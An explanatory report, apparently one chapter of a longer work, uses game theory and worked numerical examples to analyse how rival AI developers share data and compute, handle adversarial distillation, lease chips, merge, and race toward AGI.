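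They tested the contract on hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia, split among two to ten imaginary firms. Profits rose by 8% in the worst case, with two very unequal firms and an easy prediction task, and by up to 68% with several similar firms and a hard task. Diminishing returns didn't hold perfectly in this data, but a firm could gain at most 0.04% by hiding records alone, and pairs of firms that hid records together could gain at most 1.4%.

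The contract measures the number of records but not their quality, so it offers no protection against a firm that sends bad ones. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, study the incentive to send bad contributions in joint training where firms keep their data and send a central server only updates calculated from it. Each firm wants an accurate model for itself and inaccurate ones for its competitors.

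In the simplest case, the firms are estimating an average. As long as a firm gives any weight to what the others send, each of the others gains by adding random noise to its message, and always gains more by adding more. There is no equilibrium with limited distortion, and no firm benefits from training together.

Their remedy is a fine proportional to the squared distance between a firm's message and the average of all the messages. The server shares out the fines among the other firms, so honest firms pay nothing on average. For N firms, honesty is an equilibrium if the rate of the fine is above

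1 / ((N − 1)² − 1)

This is 1/3 for three firms and 1/80 for ten. For two firms the denominator is zero, so no fine is high enough. Two messages are always equally far from their average, so the server can't tell which firm lied. A pair of developers would need a third participant or some other check.

Where firms can't pay fines, the server could send less accurate results to those whose messages look suspicious. Dorner and colleagues later found a gap in their proof for this version, while trying to have a language model translate it into a form that a computer could check. A firm willing to ignore the joint result could sabotage the others without losing anything itself. The fines also worked in experiments on recognising handwriting and the sentiment of Twitter posts, where a high enough fine made it most profitable for firms to add almost no noise.

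### Copying without consent

A competitor can take data without a deal through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded in 2023, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation in its brief *Adversarial Distillation*. A company might use authorised distillation to make a smaller version of its own model. Adversarial distillation often breaks the original developer's terms of use.

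When a rival copies a developer's model, the developer's own costs don't fall, so the left-hand side of Tsoy and Konstantinov's condition is zero for it. The developer therefore loses whenever the products compete, and it has no chance to refuse or ask for a side payment.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had illicitly distilled Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The article also cites an anonymous source who said US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year. The American developers had not shown how much of China's progress depends on it. The dispute continued in September, when American companies warned the authorities about sophisticated distillation and China threatened countermeasures,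 as Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

Distillation also matters for safety. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told a US congressional committee in June 2026 that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards. His testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), lists the Forum's six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

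All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats to their models. It covers three subjects, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* and a related page: weaknesses in models, attempts to manipulate them or gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Sharing is voluntary. The Forum spent a year defining the agreement's scope with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

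People familiar with the matter told the reporters that by April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about distillation. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, and the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment. The same people said the exchange remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust law let them share. Meserole asked for clearer antitrust guidance in his testimony.

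Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) called the agreement's implementation and use unclear. The companies have not published how many warnings they exchange or whether the warnings have stopped any copying.

### Why a common outsider makes agreement easier

Tsoy and Konstantinov's model also shows why rivals would cooperate on defence before they pooled data. In the earlier example, two firms have identical products and costs of $40 and $50. Now a third company enters that can sell the same product at a cost of $50 if it can copy their answers and $58 if it can't.

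| | Profit if the outsider copies | Profit if the firms stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger firm | $400 | $484 |
| Smaller firm | $100 | $144 |
| Outsider | $100 | $16 |

Both firms gain, although pooling their data would have hurt the larger one. Each firm's costs stay the same, so neither gives the other an advantage. Buyers pay $62 instead of $60, which is one reason competition authorities might take an interest in such cooperation.

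Warnings also avoid most of the problems that make data hard to trade. A company that receives one can check it against its own records, whereas it might never notice poor training data. A warning soon goes out of date, so a partner that leaves the arrangement takes little of lasting value. Companies can also exchange warnings one at a time and stop if the others don't reciprocate.

A company might still collect warnings and contribute none, or keep quiet about an attack that exposed a weakness in its own product. The agreement's third subject, dangerous capabilities, is also more commercially sensitive than the other two, because a company that reports such a capability may reveal how far its unreleased model has advanced.

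Agreement would be harder still if the copier were an American competitor with business ties to one of the developers. Huxiu reported that xAI, which is not a member of the Forum, trained its coding model on Claude's answers. Anthropic would have to consider its lease with SpaceX, xAI's parent company, before warning other developers.

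## What does the right to leave do to an arrangement?

How far the SpaceX lease restrains Anthropic depends on how well Anthropic could do without it. In the running example a firm earned 10 a quarter by keeping the deal, 14 by cheating once and 6 outside it. If w stands for that outside option, the firm keeps the deal when

δ ≥ (14 − 10) / (14 − w)

If w rises from 6 to 8, the discount factor needed to keep the firm honest rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. When w is 9, the firm needs a discount factor of 0.8, and at 10 no firm that discounts the future at all stays honest. The thresholds are the same for a firm that cheats and leaves with its partner's data, but here a fall in rents elsewhere can raise w without anyone taking data. The fall need only help one of the two firms, because cheating by either one ends the deal.

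At 9 the arrangement still pays each firm 1 a quarter more than working alone, so losing it would be a breakdown.

### Why a firm signs more readily if it can leave

The right to leave also protects a firm whose partner cheats. Suppose a firm with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 doesn't know whether a new partner is honest. An honest partner adds 4 a quarter permanently, which is worth 40 today. A dishonest partner takes the firm's chips and leaves it earning 2 a quarter, 4 less than it would earn alone.

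If the firm can leave after one quarter, it risks 4 to gain 40, so it should sign as long as the chance of an honest partner is above 1 in 11. It risks more if it has to keep supplying chips for longer.

| Earliest exit | Loss if the partner cheats | Chance of an honest partner needed |
|---|---|---|
| After one quarter | 4 | 9% |
| After one year | 13.8 | 26% |
| After three years | 28.7 | 42% |

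When a court can't enforce an agreement, the right to leave early makes it safer for a firm to deal with a partner it doesn't know well. But that right also weakens the penalty for cheating if the cheat can easily find another partner.

### Moving on to the next partner

So far we have assumed that a firm that cheats must work alone afterwards. But if there are many possible partners and none can check its history, it can cheat one, leave and start again with another. *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2009) models a society like this. Players meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. After each round, either player can end the partnership and return to the pool, where the next partner knows nothing about the previous partnership.

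Partners in such a society can't all cooperate from the first day. If they did, a firm could earn 14 every quarter instead of 10 by cheating its partner, leaving, and doing the same to the next one. The threat to end the arrangement wouldn't deter the firm, because it already planned to leave.

New partners therefore need a period in which they gain little from each other. An early version of the article, *Efficiency and Diversity in Voluntarily Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2006), works out how long it has to be. Suppose that new partners share nothing for the first T quarters and earn 6 each, then cooperate and earn 10 each for as long as neither cheats. A firm that cheats during the cooperative phase gains 4 at once. It then spends T quarters earning 6 with a new partner when it could have been earning 10 with the old one. Cheating doesn't pay if

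4δ + 4δ² + … + 4δ^T ≥ 4

A slow start of one quarter is never enough, because δ is below 1. Two quarters are enough at δ = 0.9, since 3.6 + 3.24 is more than 4. If the reward for cheating rose from 14 to 18, the right-hand side would be 8 and the partners would need three quarters. More patient partners can manage with a shorter slow start: two quarters work if δ is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54. No slow start works if δ is below 0.5, which was the threshold when a cheat had nowhere else to go.

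Even when everyone is honest, firms lose from the slow start. At δ = 0.9, each firm loses 7.6 of the 40 that cooperation would have been worth by going two quarters without sharing. Any single pair would prefer to skip the slow start, and could do so safely if all the other pairs kept it, because a firm that cheated would still face a slow start with its next partner. But if every pair skipped it, firms would again gain by cheating one partner and moving to the next.

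Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara also find that a society does better if its members differ a little. In their numerical example, one round of holding back is not quite enough, so if everyone follows the same plan, they must all hold back for two. A mixture in which some hold back for one round and the rest for two is also stable, and everyone earns more on average. Some partnerships fail in this mixture because one player starts to cooperate while the other is still holding back. That risk helps deter cheats, who would face it again with each new partner.

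In *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, a player can also write a reference for its partner once the two have begun to cooperate. A player with a letter can begin cooperating sooner with its next partner, even though nobody can verify what the letter says.

The largest AI developers are few and newspapers report their disputes, so a company that cheated SpaceX could hardly start again without its history being known. The model better fits customers who use personal accounts, such as the xAI engineers who reportedly kept copying Claude's answers, because a new account has no history. Anthropic could make new accounts less useful to a copier by giving them small allowances at first or asking for proof of identity, though this would somewhat inconvenience honest customers.

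Cloud companies demand 30% upfront or a guarantor, presumably mainly to protect the owner from tenants that can't pay, but this also makes it expensive to start again elsewhere. The SpaceX lease began small and grew, though that may be entirely because of SpaceX's delivery schedule.

### How much the start has to cost

*Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) extends this reasoning to games in which the two players have different moves and payoffs. The players agree on a sequence of moves with a costly opening, which the paper calls *hazing*. If one player departs from the sequence, the other leaves and starts it again with somebody new. The paper cites simulations in which most learning agents came to follow Out-for-Tat, the rule of leaving any partner that cheats.

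In the first example, each player can cooperate fully, cooperate a little or cheat. When both make the same choice, each earns 8, 2 or 1, respectively. Cheating a partner that cooperates fully earns 17, and cheating one that cooperates a little earns 11. Suppose everyone plans to cheat in round one, cooperate a little in round two and cooperate fully from then on. A player that cheats in round two, leaves and starts again averages (1 + 11)/2 = 6 a round. One that waits until round three to cheat averages (1 + 2 + 17)/3, or about 6.7. Both averages are below the 8 a round they would get by staying. Without the middle round, cheating would average (1 + 17)/2 = 9, so players would do better by cheating and leaving than by following the plan.

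For the general test, Fleischmann and colleagues add up what a player has given up so far, relative to its long-run average under the plan. If players are patient enough, the plan holds exactly when this sum is always larger than what the player could gain over that average by cheating in the next round. In the example, the player has given up 7 + 6 = 13 by round three and could then gain 17 − 8 = 9 by cheating. In the running example, two firms each give up 4 in a quarter of sharing nothing and could later gain 4 by cheating. The two amounts are equal, so the firms need a second quarter, as found above.

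Fleischmann and colleagues also prove which outcomes partners can reach this way. Patient players can reach an outcome if there is a pair of opening moves against which neither player, even with its best reply, could earn as much as its long-run average under the plan. They do it by repeating those moves for long enough. If every pair of moves would let at least one player earn more than its long-run average, no opening works, however patient the players are. Two developers can open by sharing nothing, because a firm whose partner shares nothing can't earn more than 6. So terms of 12 and 8 can last, just as terms of 10 and 10 can.

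Players sometimes do better by taking turns than by cooperating steadily. In the same example, two players that alternate between being cheated and cheating average (0 + 17)/2 = 8.5 each, compared with 8 from steady cooperation. But taking turns is risky when players are free to leave. In another example, the only safe outcomes give one player 1 and the other 0, and each player loses 100 in any mismatch. If the agreed sequence favours the first player in round one, that player can leave after that round and take the same role with a new partner, collecting 1 every time. A developer that gets a shared cluster first could likewise leave before its partner's turn.

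The opening can also be unfair. One of their games gives both players 99 a round for cooperating, but the opening that gives up the least payoff gives one player 50 and the other 5. Finding such an opening is NP-hard in general, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Fleischmann and colleagues give a workable algorithm for cases where the players' final payoffs add up to the largest possible total, provided the payoffs are not huge numbers. Two firms with only a few choices wouldn't need it.

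### When a supplier can charge more later

A firm that can't leave quickly is vulnerable even if its partner keeps every term of the contract. A developer that moves onto a supplier's chips adapts its software to them, plans launches around them and stops looking for other sites. The supplier can then raise the rent by up to what leaving would cost the developer, without improving its service. Economists call this *hold-up*.

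Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenant earns 10 a month from a cluster and pays 4 in rent, leaving 6. Either side can leave on three months' notice, but the tenant would need six months to find and set up a replacement at the same rent. If the supplier gives notice, the tenant has no chips for three months and loses 3 × 6 = 18. It would therefore pay up to 18 extra to keep them. In general the most a supplier can extract is

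(months to rebuild − months of notice) × tenant's monthly profit

which is 36 with no notice and nothing with six months' notice.

The supplier won't necessarily get the full 18 that the tenant saves by staying, because the supplier loses rent while the building is empty. If finding a new tenant would take two months, carrying out the threat would cost the supplier 8. Together the two sides save 18 + 8 = 26 if the tenant stays, and if they split that equally, the tenant pays 5 on top of its rent. If the supplier could fill the space the same day, the tenant would pay 9 extra.

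Hold-up does more damage when the tenant sees it coming. Suppose adapting its software to the site would cost the tenant 10 and then bring in an extra 15. If the tenant expects the supplier to take half of the 15 in higher rent, it expects to get back only 7.5 for the 10 it would spend. So it doesn't adapt the software, and the two companies miss out on a joint gain of 5.

A non-cancellable term fixes the rent until it ends, but the tenant's protection shrinks as the end approaches, until only the notice period is left. A tenant that needs six months to replace the capacity and has three months' notice should start three months before the term ends. The first of Anthropic's SpaceX agreements could end in April 2027. If replacing that capacity takes six months, Anthropic would need to start by October 2026 to be safe.

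Musk promised in May that SpaceX would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" if it took the chips back, according to Reuters' *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six-month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. A transition period longer than 90 days could close the gap, but no published term requires one, so Anthropic would have to rely on SpaceX wanting other tenants to trust it.

Using several suppliers also limits the damage. If the tenant in the example had split its cluster equally between two sites, notice from one would cost it 9 instead of 18, and less if the other site had room to spare. In return it would have to make its software run in both places and might pay more for smaller lots. (Common ownership of the tenant and the site is another remedy.)

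Anthropic already uses several suppliers. Leasing some chips directly lets it commit to data centre space and the hardware inside separately, according to IBTimes UK. If it had a dispute with a landlord, it could in principle move the chips. But by November it had taken on about $900.9 billion in total commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Long commitments like these reduce the risk of losing chips, but they don't protect it if demand falls.

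### SpaceX's letter to the regulator

The same right to leave can be worth much more to one company than to another. The best evidence is a letter that SpaceX's lawyers sent to the SEC on 1 June 2026, before SpaceX went public. The SEC published the correspondence on 13 July, according to McKenna and Usvyatsky (2026) in *Post-mortem*.

The regulator's staff had asked whether SpaceX had considered filing its Anthropic agreements for investors to read. Companies don't have to file contracts made in the ordinary course of business, but one of the few exceptions covers contracts on which the business substantially depends. SpaceX replied that it didn't depend on Anthropic in this sense, for two reasons that Cape Fear Advisors quote. First, if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because compute was so scarce, or SpaceX could use it for its own models.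 Second, SpaceX argued that it couldn't be substantially dependent on agreements that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. It added that it had negotiated the clause partly for this flexibility.

Both companies had the same notice period, but the shortage favored SpaceX, because in a shortage an owner can easily find another tenant while a tenant would struggle to find another 325,000 chips. In the example above, SpaceX could fill its building the same day, while Anthropic would have three months to find replacement chips.

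SpaceX disclosed its lease with Google four days after the letter, which supports its claim that the agreements are replaceable. But Google leased about 110,000 chips, a third of what Anthropic was then renting, and SpaceX had an interest in making that claim so that it could keep the agreements out of its filings. Replacing Anthropic has since become harder, because Anthropic now appears to supply more than a third of SpaceX's revenue.

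If chips became plentiful, the advantage could also shift to Anthropic, which could move somewhere cheaper while SpaceX looked for a tenant. The rent under a lease that either side can cancel therefore roughly follows the market, with a three-month delay. It can stay above the market rent by up to the tenant's cost of moving, or below it by up to the owner's cost of finding another tenant.

Other contracts give the parties unequal rights to leave. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Google could leave the deal or take fewer chips until SpaceX delivered them.

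### When two of three can leave together

Arrangements with three or more members have another weakness, because some members can leave as a group. Suppose three developers would each earn 10 a quarter alone. Any two would earn a combined 30 by sharing a data centre, and all three would earn a combined 40.

If the three split the 40 equally, each gets about 13.3. Two of them together have 26.7, so they would do better to leave and earn 30. Uneven splits don't help. Let the shares be a, b and c. To keep every pair from leaving, the three firms need

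a + b ≥ 30, a + c ≥ 30 and b + c ≥ 30

Adding these gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 90, so the total must be at least 45, and no division of 40 can satisfy every pair.

The *core* is the set of divisions that no member or group of members could improve on by leaving. It is empty when the trio earns 40. At 45 it contains only the equal split of 15 each. At 48 it contains every division that gives no firm more than 18, so the firms have some room to bargain.

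If the trio earns 40, splitting up loses nothing, because a pair earns 30 and a lone firm earns 10. If it earns 44, the trio is the most productive arrangement but still isn't stable. Two firms might leave and take 15 each. The third could then offer one of them 16 and keep 14, and the bidding would go on as it does among allies in a zero-sum contest.

A small exit fee would be enough to stop firms from leaving. An equal split of 44 gives each pair about 29.3, so a fee of 0.34 a quarter for each departing firm would make leaving worse than staying. A notice period has a similar effect if departing firms have to wait for their gains.

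The trio can also be stable if one member is indispensable. Suppose firm A owns the only suitable site, so B and C earn 10 each without A. Then the core isn't empty even if the trio earns only 40 in total, but the only division in it gives 20 to A and 10 each to B and C. A takes the whole gain from cooperating, and B and C have no reason to leave because they would earn no more elsewhere.

Sakr, Araldo and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory*, study a group with a member like A. A phone network operator and several service companies jointly pay for computers at the edge of the network, close to users. The operator owns the sites, so nothing gets built without it. The service companies collect the revenue, and the group then shares it. Sakr and colleagues prove that if the partners judge by expected revenue, the core always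 contains at least one division.

Actual revenue may differ from what they expected. A group that had to be stable in every possible case would hardly ever invest, so Sakr and colleagues instead calculate a minimum probability that it is stable. They first work out how far each company's total revenue can stray from the forecast before some members might want to leave. Suppose that margin is 10 and the standard deviation of each company's revenue is 2. The chance that one company stays within the margin is at least

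1 − (2/10)² = 96%

and for three companies whose revenues vary independently it is at least 0.96³, or about 88%. With a standard deviation of 5 the guarantee falls to 42%, and at 10 it falls to zero. A guarantee of zero doesn't mean that the group will break up, only that this method can't rule it out.

They also calculate a minimum probability that nobody loses money, which is easier to satisfy. If the group expects revenue of 100, pays 70 for the computers and faces a standard deviation of 15 in total revenue, the probability is at least

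1 / (1 + 15²/(100 − 70)²) = 80%

In the simulations, the guarantee of stability reached 100% when the service companies were of similar size. When revenues varied a lot, the guarantee could be close to useless even though the investment was still profitable.

Rival AI developers differ from these companies in two ways. Sakr and colleagues can treat the service companies' revenues as independent because the companies have separate users, whereas a customer who leaves one chatbot often goes to another. The phone network's partners also put in their money at the start for the whole investment period, which is five years in the paper's example, while partners with 90-day exits could leave as soon as revenue disappointed them.

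## Does a merger end the disputes?

A merger takes away the right to leave. The two developers in the running example earn 20 a quarter if they cooperate and 12 if they don't, and they keep the extra 8 only if both value the future enough not to cheat. If one buys the other, the combined company earns the 20 no matter how little it values the future, because a division that cheated the other would only move the owner's money between them.

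Common ownership also removes the commitment problem that stopped a supplier from renting chips to a rival. A company that owned both would put the chips wherever they earned more. It would ignore any shift in next year's earnings between the two because it would collect them either way. Neither business would need a promise from the other, and if a launch slipped, the owner could move the chips back without a negotiation.

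### What the seller gives up

The property-rights theory of the firm, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed in articles of 1986 and 1990, offers an explanation of why companies don't merge until only one is left, despite the problems that common ownership solves. No contract covers every situation, and the owner of the asset decides what to do in those it leaves out. A merger moves that power from the seller to the buyer. People who expect to have less say later, and so a smaller share of the proceeds, put less into the business now.

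If the tenant in the hold-up example bought the site, it would keep the whole 15 gained by adapting its software, so it would spend the 10 to adapt it.

But suppose the supplier's engineers could spend 10 on finding a better way to run the chips, worth 16 to this tenant. While they own the site, they could instead use the method for other customers and earn 8. In a negotiation with the tenant, they would get that 8 plus half of the remaining 8, or 12, which is more than the 10 they spent. Once they have sold the site, they have nowhere else to use the method, so they would get only half of 16, or 8, and they don't develop it.

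| Owner of the site | Tenant adapts its software | Engineers improve the site | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | No | Yes | 6 |
| Tenant | Yes | No | 5 |

In this example, the purchase ends the hold-up but leaves the two sides slightly worse off in total. With other numbers, it would leave them better off. The side whose extra effort matters more should own the asset. The buyer could offer the engineers a bonus for inventing a new method, but only if it could describe the method in a contract beforehand.

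Much of an AI developer's value lies in what its researchers know, and they can resign even after a buyer has acquired the company's chips and trained models.

### When the outsider gains most

Even if everyone works as hard as before, two firms can earn less by merging than they did separately. Stephen Salant, Sheldon Switzer and Robert Reynolds showed this in 1983 for markets in which firms choose how much to sell, like the one in the data-pooling example. Suppose three identical firms each have a cost of $10 a unit, and the price is $22 minus $1 for every unit sold by the three together. Each firm sells 3 units at $13 and makes a profit of $9.

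Now suppose two of them merge. If the third company kept selling 3 units, the merged company would cut its sales from 6 to 4.5, raise the price to $14.50 and earn 20.25, up from the 18 that the pair earned before. But the third company sells more at the higher price, so the merged company cuts back further. They settle at 4 units each and a price of $14. The merged company earns 16, 2 less than the pair earned separately, and the third company's profit rises from 9 to 16.

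So each firm would rather the other two merged without it. A merger of all three would earn 36, or 12 each, but a firm that expects the others to merge anyway can earn 16 by staying out. In this kind of market, a merger that saves no costs is profitable only if it includes at least 80% of the firms.

Savings can reverse the result. If merging cuts the company's cost by s dollars a unit, its profit becomes

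((12 + 2s) / 3)²

which is above 18 once s is more than about $0.36, or under 4% of the original cost. Customers need a much larger saving. The price after the merger is 14 − s/3, so it gets back to $13 only if the saving reaches $3 a unit, or 30%. Anywhere between those two figures, the merger pays the firms and costs their customers money.

AI developers could save more by training fewer models. A developer trains a model once however many people use it, so a merged company could train one model instead of two. If training costs each firm more than 2 in the example, that saving alone makes the merger profitable, and the price still rises to $14. Serving customers takes only a minor share of Anthropic's compute spending, so the possible saving is large. However, the saving depends on closing one of the two research programmes. Chips in different places also don't combine into one large training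 cluster, as SpaceX found when it tried to link its Memphis campuses.

Raymond Deneckere and Carl Davidson showed in 1985 that mergers are usually profitable when firms set prices for products that differ, because rivals respond to the merged firm's higher prices by raising their own. Chatbot subscriptions look more like this kind of market. But while compute is scarce, a developer can't sell more than its chips can serve, which is closer to choosing quantities.

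### Would fewer developers be safer?

Some economists care about the number of developers for a different reason. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists teach, the model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that one firm could cause a catastrophe that would hurt them all.

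When the same pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed. One reason is that a firm with more rivals gains proportionally more by moving resources from safety to speed. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, and its own safety work matters only if it wins. If two firms each spend 10 on speed and one moves 1 more from safety to speed, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 11/21, or 52.4%, a proportional increase of about 5%. With five such firms, the same move raises its chance from 20% to 11/51, or 21.6%, an increase of about 8%. The proportional increase is what counts because the firm's reduced safety work does harm only if it wins.

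Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms, above which firms expect to lose from AGI rather than gain, but race anyway. In an invented example, AGI goes wrong 30% of the time and every firm loses 100; otherwise the winner gets 120. With two equal firms, each expects 0.7 × 60 − 30 = 12. With five, each expects 0.7 × 24 − 30 = −13.2. But a firm that drops out still expects to lose 30, so it does better to stay in. Dziuda uses this to explain why some AI executives warn about the dangers and keep building.

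Whether a limit on compute reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on the same critical number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number, they can also make a catastrophe less likely, because each firm can invest in both safety and speed. A limit on compute would then increase the risk. Above the critical number, extra resources raise the risk and a limit helps. Dziuda therefore suggests reducing the number of competitors and giving more support to those that remain.

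*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) also reaches a divided answer, but by a different argument. In its main example, safety work and performance each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, and θ measures how much extra danger comes with extra performance. Doubling the compute for both multiplies a firm's safety by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ), which is 0.71 when θ is 2 and 1.19 when θ is 0.5. More expensive compute therefore makes firms safer only if θ is above 1. Nobody has measured θ for the most capable models.

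*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a sense of how large these effects could be by calculating the risk from when AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human experts in every field.

| Developers racing | Compute spent on advancing capabilities | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
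| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| All bound by one rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A single owner of all the developers would face the same choice as in the last row, because it would have no rivals to win customers from. The levels mean little, since Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it. The direction of the change is more informative, but it doesn't describe a merger exactly. Each of Gan's developers has its own compute, so going from three developers to two removes a third of the chips, whereas a merged company would keep them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's resources fixed, which is closer to a merger.

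*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier: a single developer is safest, two rivals are the worst case, and further rivals reduce the recklessness. In that model, the least careful firm sets the risk for everybody, whether or not it wins. Adding rivals therefore doesn't reduce the damage from cutting safety, but it does reduce the gain. In the arithmetic above, the extra unit of speed added 2.4 percentage points to a firm's chance of winning against one rival and only 1.6 against four. Polborn's condition implies, however, that a third firm makes the race safer only if the most reckless firm values winning less than it fears the catastrophe, both measured against losing the race and surviving.

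Polborn also finds that the firm that most wants to win determines how much restraint is possible, and that the others match it. If so, merging two cautious developers would do little for safety, while a cautious developer that bought the most reckless one could improve it a lot. If the reckless developer were the buyer, its managers could end up in charge of both.

These models also leave out most of the case against concentration. Gan's has no prices or consumers, so it leaves out the fact that a single owner's customers would pay more and have no alternative. Researchers would have only one employer, and governments only one supplier. There would also be no rivals that might find the owner's mistakes or punish its bad judgement, so its caution would be only as good as that judgement. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) gives the political objection on behalf of OpenAI, warning against a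 future in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence. OpenAI is likely to be one of those companies, which makes the warning less disinterested than it sounds, but the worry doesn't depend on who raises it.

A public project, like a merger, could bring a more careful developer into the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety ahead of speed could improve matters in some circumstances by encouraging private rivals to slow down. Competition authorities might block a merger even if it would improve safety.

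### Fights over compute inside Google

Google designs AI chips, owns data centres and employs the researchers who build Gemini, so it needs no contract with another company to use its chips for its models. Its researchers are still fiercely divided over which projects should get the compute, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Hindustan Times. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, the AI lab that Google bought in 2014, and ran it until he became its chairman in August. He has expressed frustration that long-term research gets too little compute.

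The dispute over this quarter's chips is as zero-sum inside Google as it would be between two companies, but Sergey Brin can end it by overruling the formal process. This is quick and avoids the ten-quarter wait that two stubborn firms might face. However, the losing team can't sue, take its chips elsewhere or easily buy more from another team, so its members' main alternative is to resign.

Noam Shazeer left Google soon after it moved some of his compute to another project. The deal that brought him back from his own start-up had evidently given him no lasting control over the chips he needed. Moving the compute wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the other project may have been worth more to Google than keeping him. His departure fits the property-rights theory, because the bought-out side had lost its say over the machines and took its know-how to a competitor.

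SpaceX has the same kind of dispute internally. It has merged xAI into a single AI unit with Grok and the social network X, so its managers now divide Colossus II between Grok and paying tenants. If xAI's reported copying of Claude continued after the Memphis lease was signed, common ownership also didn't make SpaceX's divisions act consistently.

A purchase can also start a dispute with a company outside the deal. SpaceX has bought Cursor, the coding start-up on which it held an option, and renamed Cursor's product Grok Build. The product ran partly on OpenAI's models. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, OpenAI told SpaceX in August that it intended to end the supply contract on 12 November because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI did not cut off access on that date, and on 2 December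 the two companies announced a new agreement with stronger protections for OpenAI's models and their outputs. They reached this agreement even though Elon Musk had recently lost a $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI.

### One AI system with two owners

Two developers could stay separate and jointly own a single AI system, which Torges saw as one way to stop their systems from fighting. They would have to agree on how the system should weigh their interests. Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that a fixed weighting, such as half each, can leave both owners worse off than they need to be if they disagree about what will happen in the future.

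In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake they haven't seen yet. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it's red and to Bob when it's green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second rule, although neither cares about the colour.

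No fixed weighting of their interests produces that rule, because the robot would give Alice the whole cake only if her weight were above 2/3, and then it would give her the green one too. Critch and Russell prove that if an arrangement can't be improved for one owner without hurting the other, it must multiply each owner's starting weight by the probability that owner gave to what the system later observed. Alice and Bob start at 50% each. When the cake turns out to be red, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so Alice has 90% of the total and gets the cake. If they had agreed about the odds, their shares would have stayed at 50% each.

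Suppose two developers own a system that assigns time on a shared cluster. One thinks there is an 80% chance that demand for coding tools will double in the first year, and the other puts it at 40%. If demand doubles, the weights the system gives their interests go from 50 and 50 to 67 and 33. After three such results in a row, the weights are 89 and 11, and the system works almost entirely for the owner that forecast better.

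By then the other owner has a strong reason to leave. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the owners must remain willing to honour the arrangement after its bets are settled, which is the commitment problem again. Their result also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs, have stopped persuading each other, and don't interfere with the system once it is running. It doesn't determine the starting weights, so the developers would still have to bargain over those.

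The bet may not be a good idea for the pair, either. Each expects 27 from it, but once they see the cake, one has 30 and the other has nothing. Cutting the cake in half would have given them 40 in total. They both like the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the cake.

Critch and Russell feared that if two nations couldn't agree on what a shared system should do, each would rush to build its own and give too little attention to safety. AI developers can also build their own systems instead of sharing one, and most already do.

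### Stakes without control

Google and Amazon own parts of Anthropic but do not run it. Such a stake gives the holder a share of a rival's earnings without the right to decide how the rival uses its chips, so it changes the holder's incentives more than its power over the rival.

In the running example, suppose one developer owns a fraction e of the other, and a cheated partner earns 2 in the quarter when it happens. If the holder cheats, it still gains 4 directly, but its stake loses 8e, and in every later quarter it gives up 4 + 4e. The lowest discount factor at which it stays honest is

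(1 − 2e) / (2 − e)

This is 0.5 with no stake, about 0.42 with a 10% stake and 0.33 with a 20% stake. With a 50% stake, the holder has no reason to cheat. The formula is the same as for a developer that resents its rival's earnings, but with the sign reversed.

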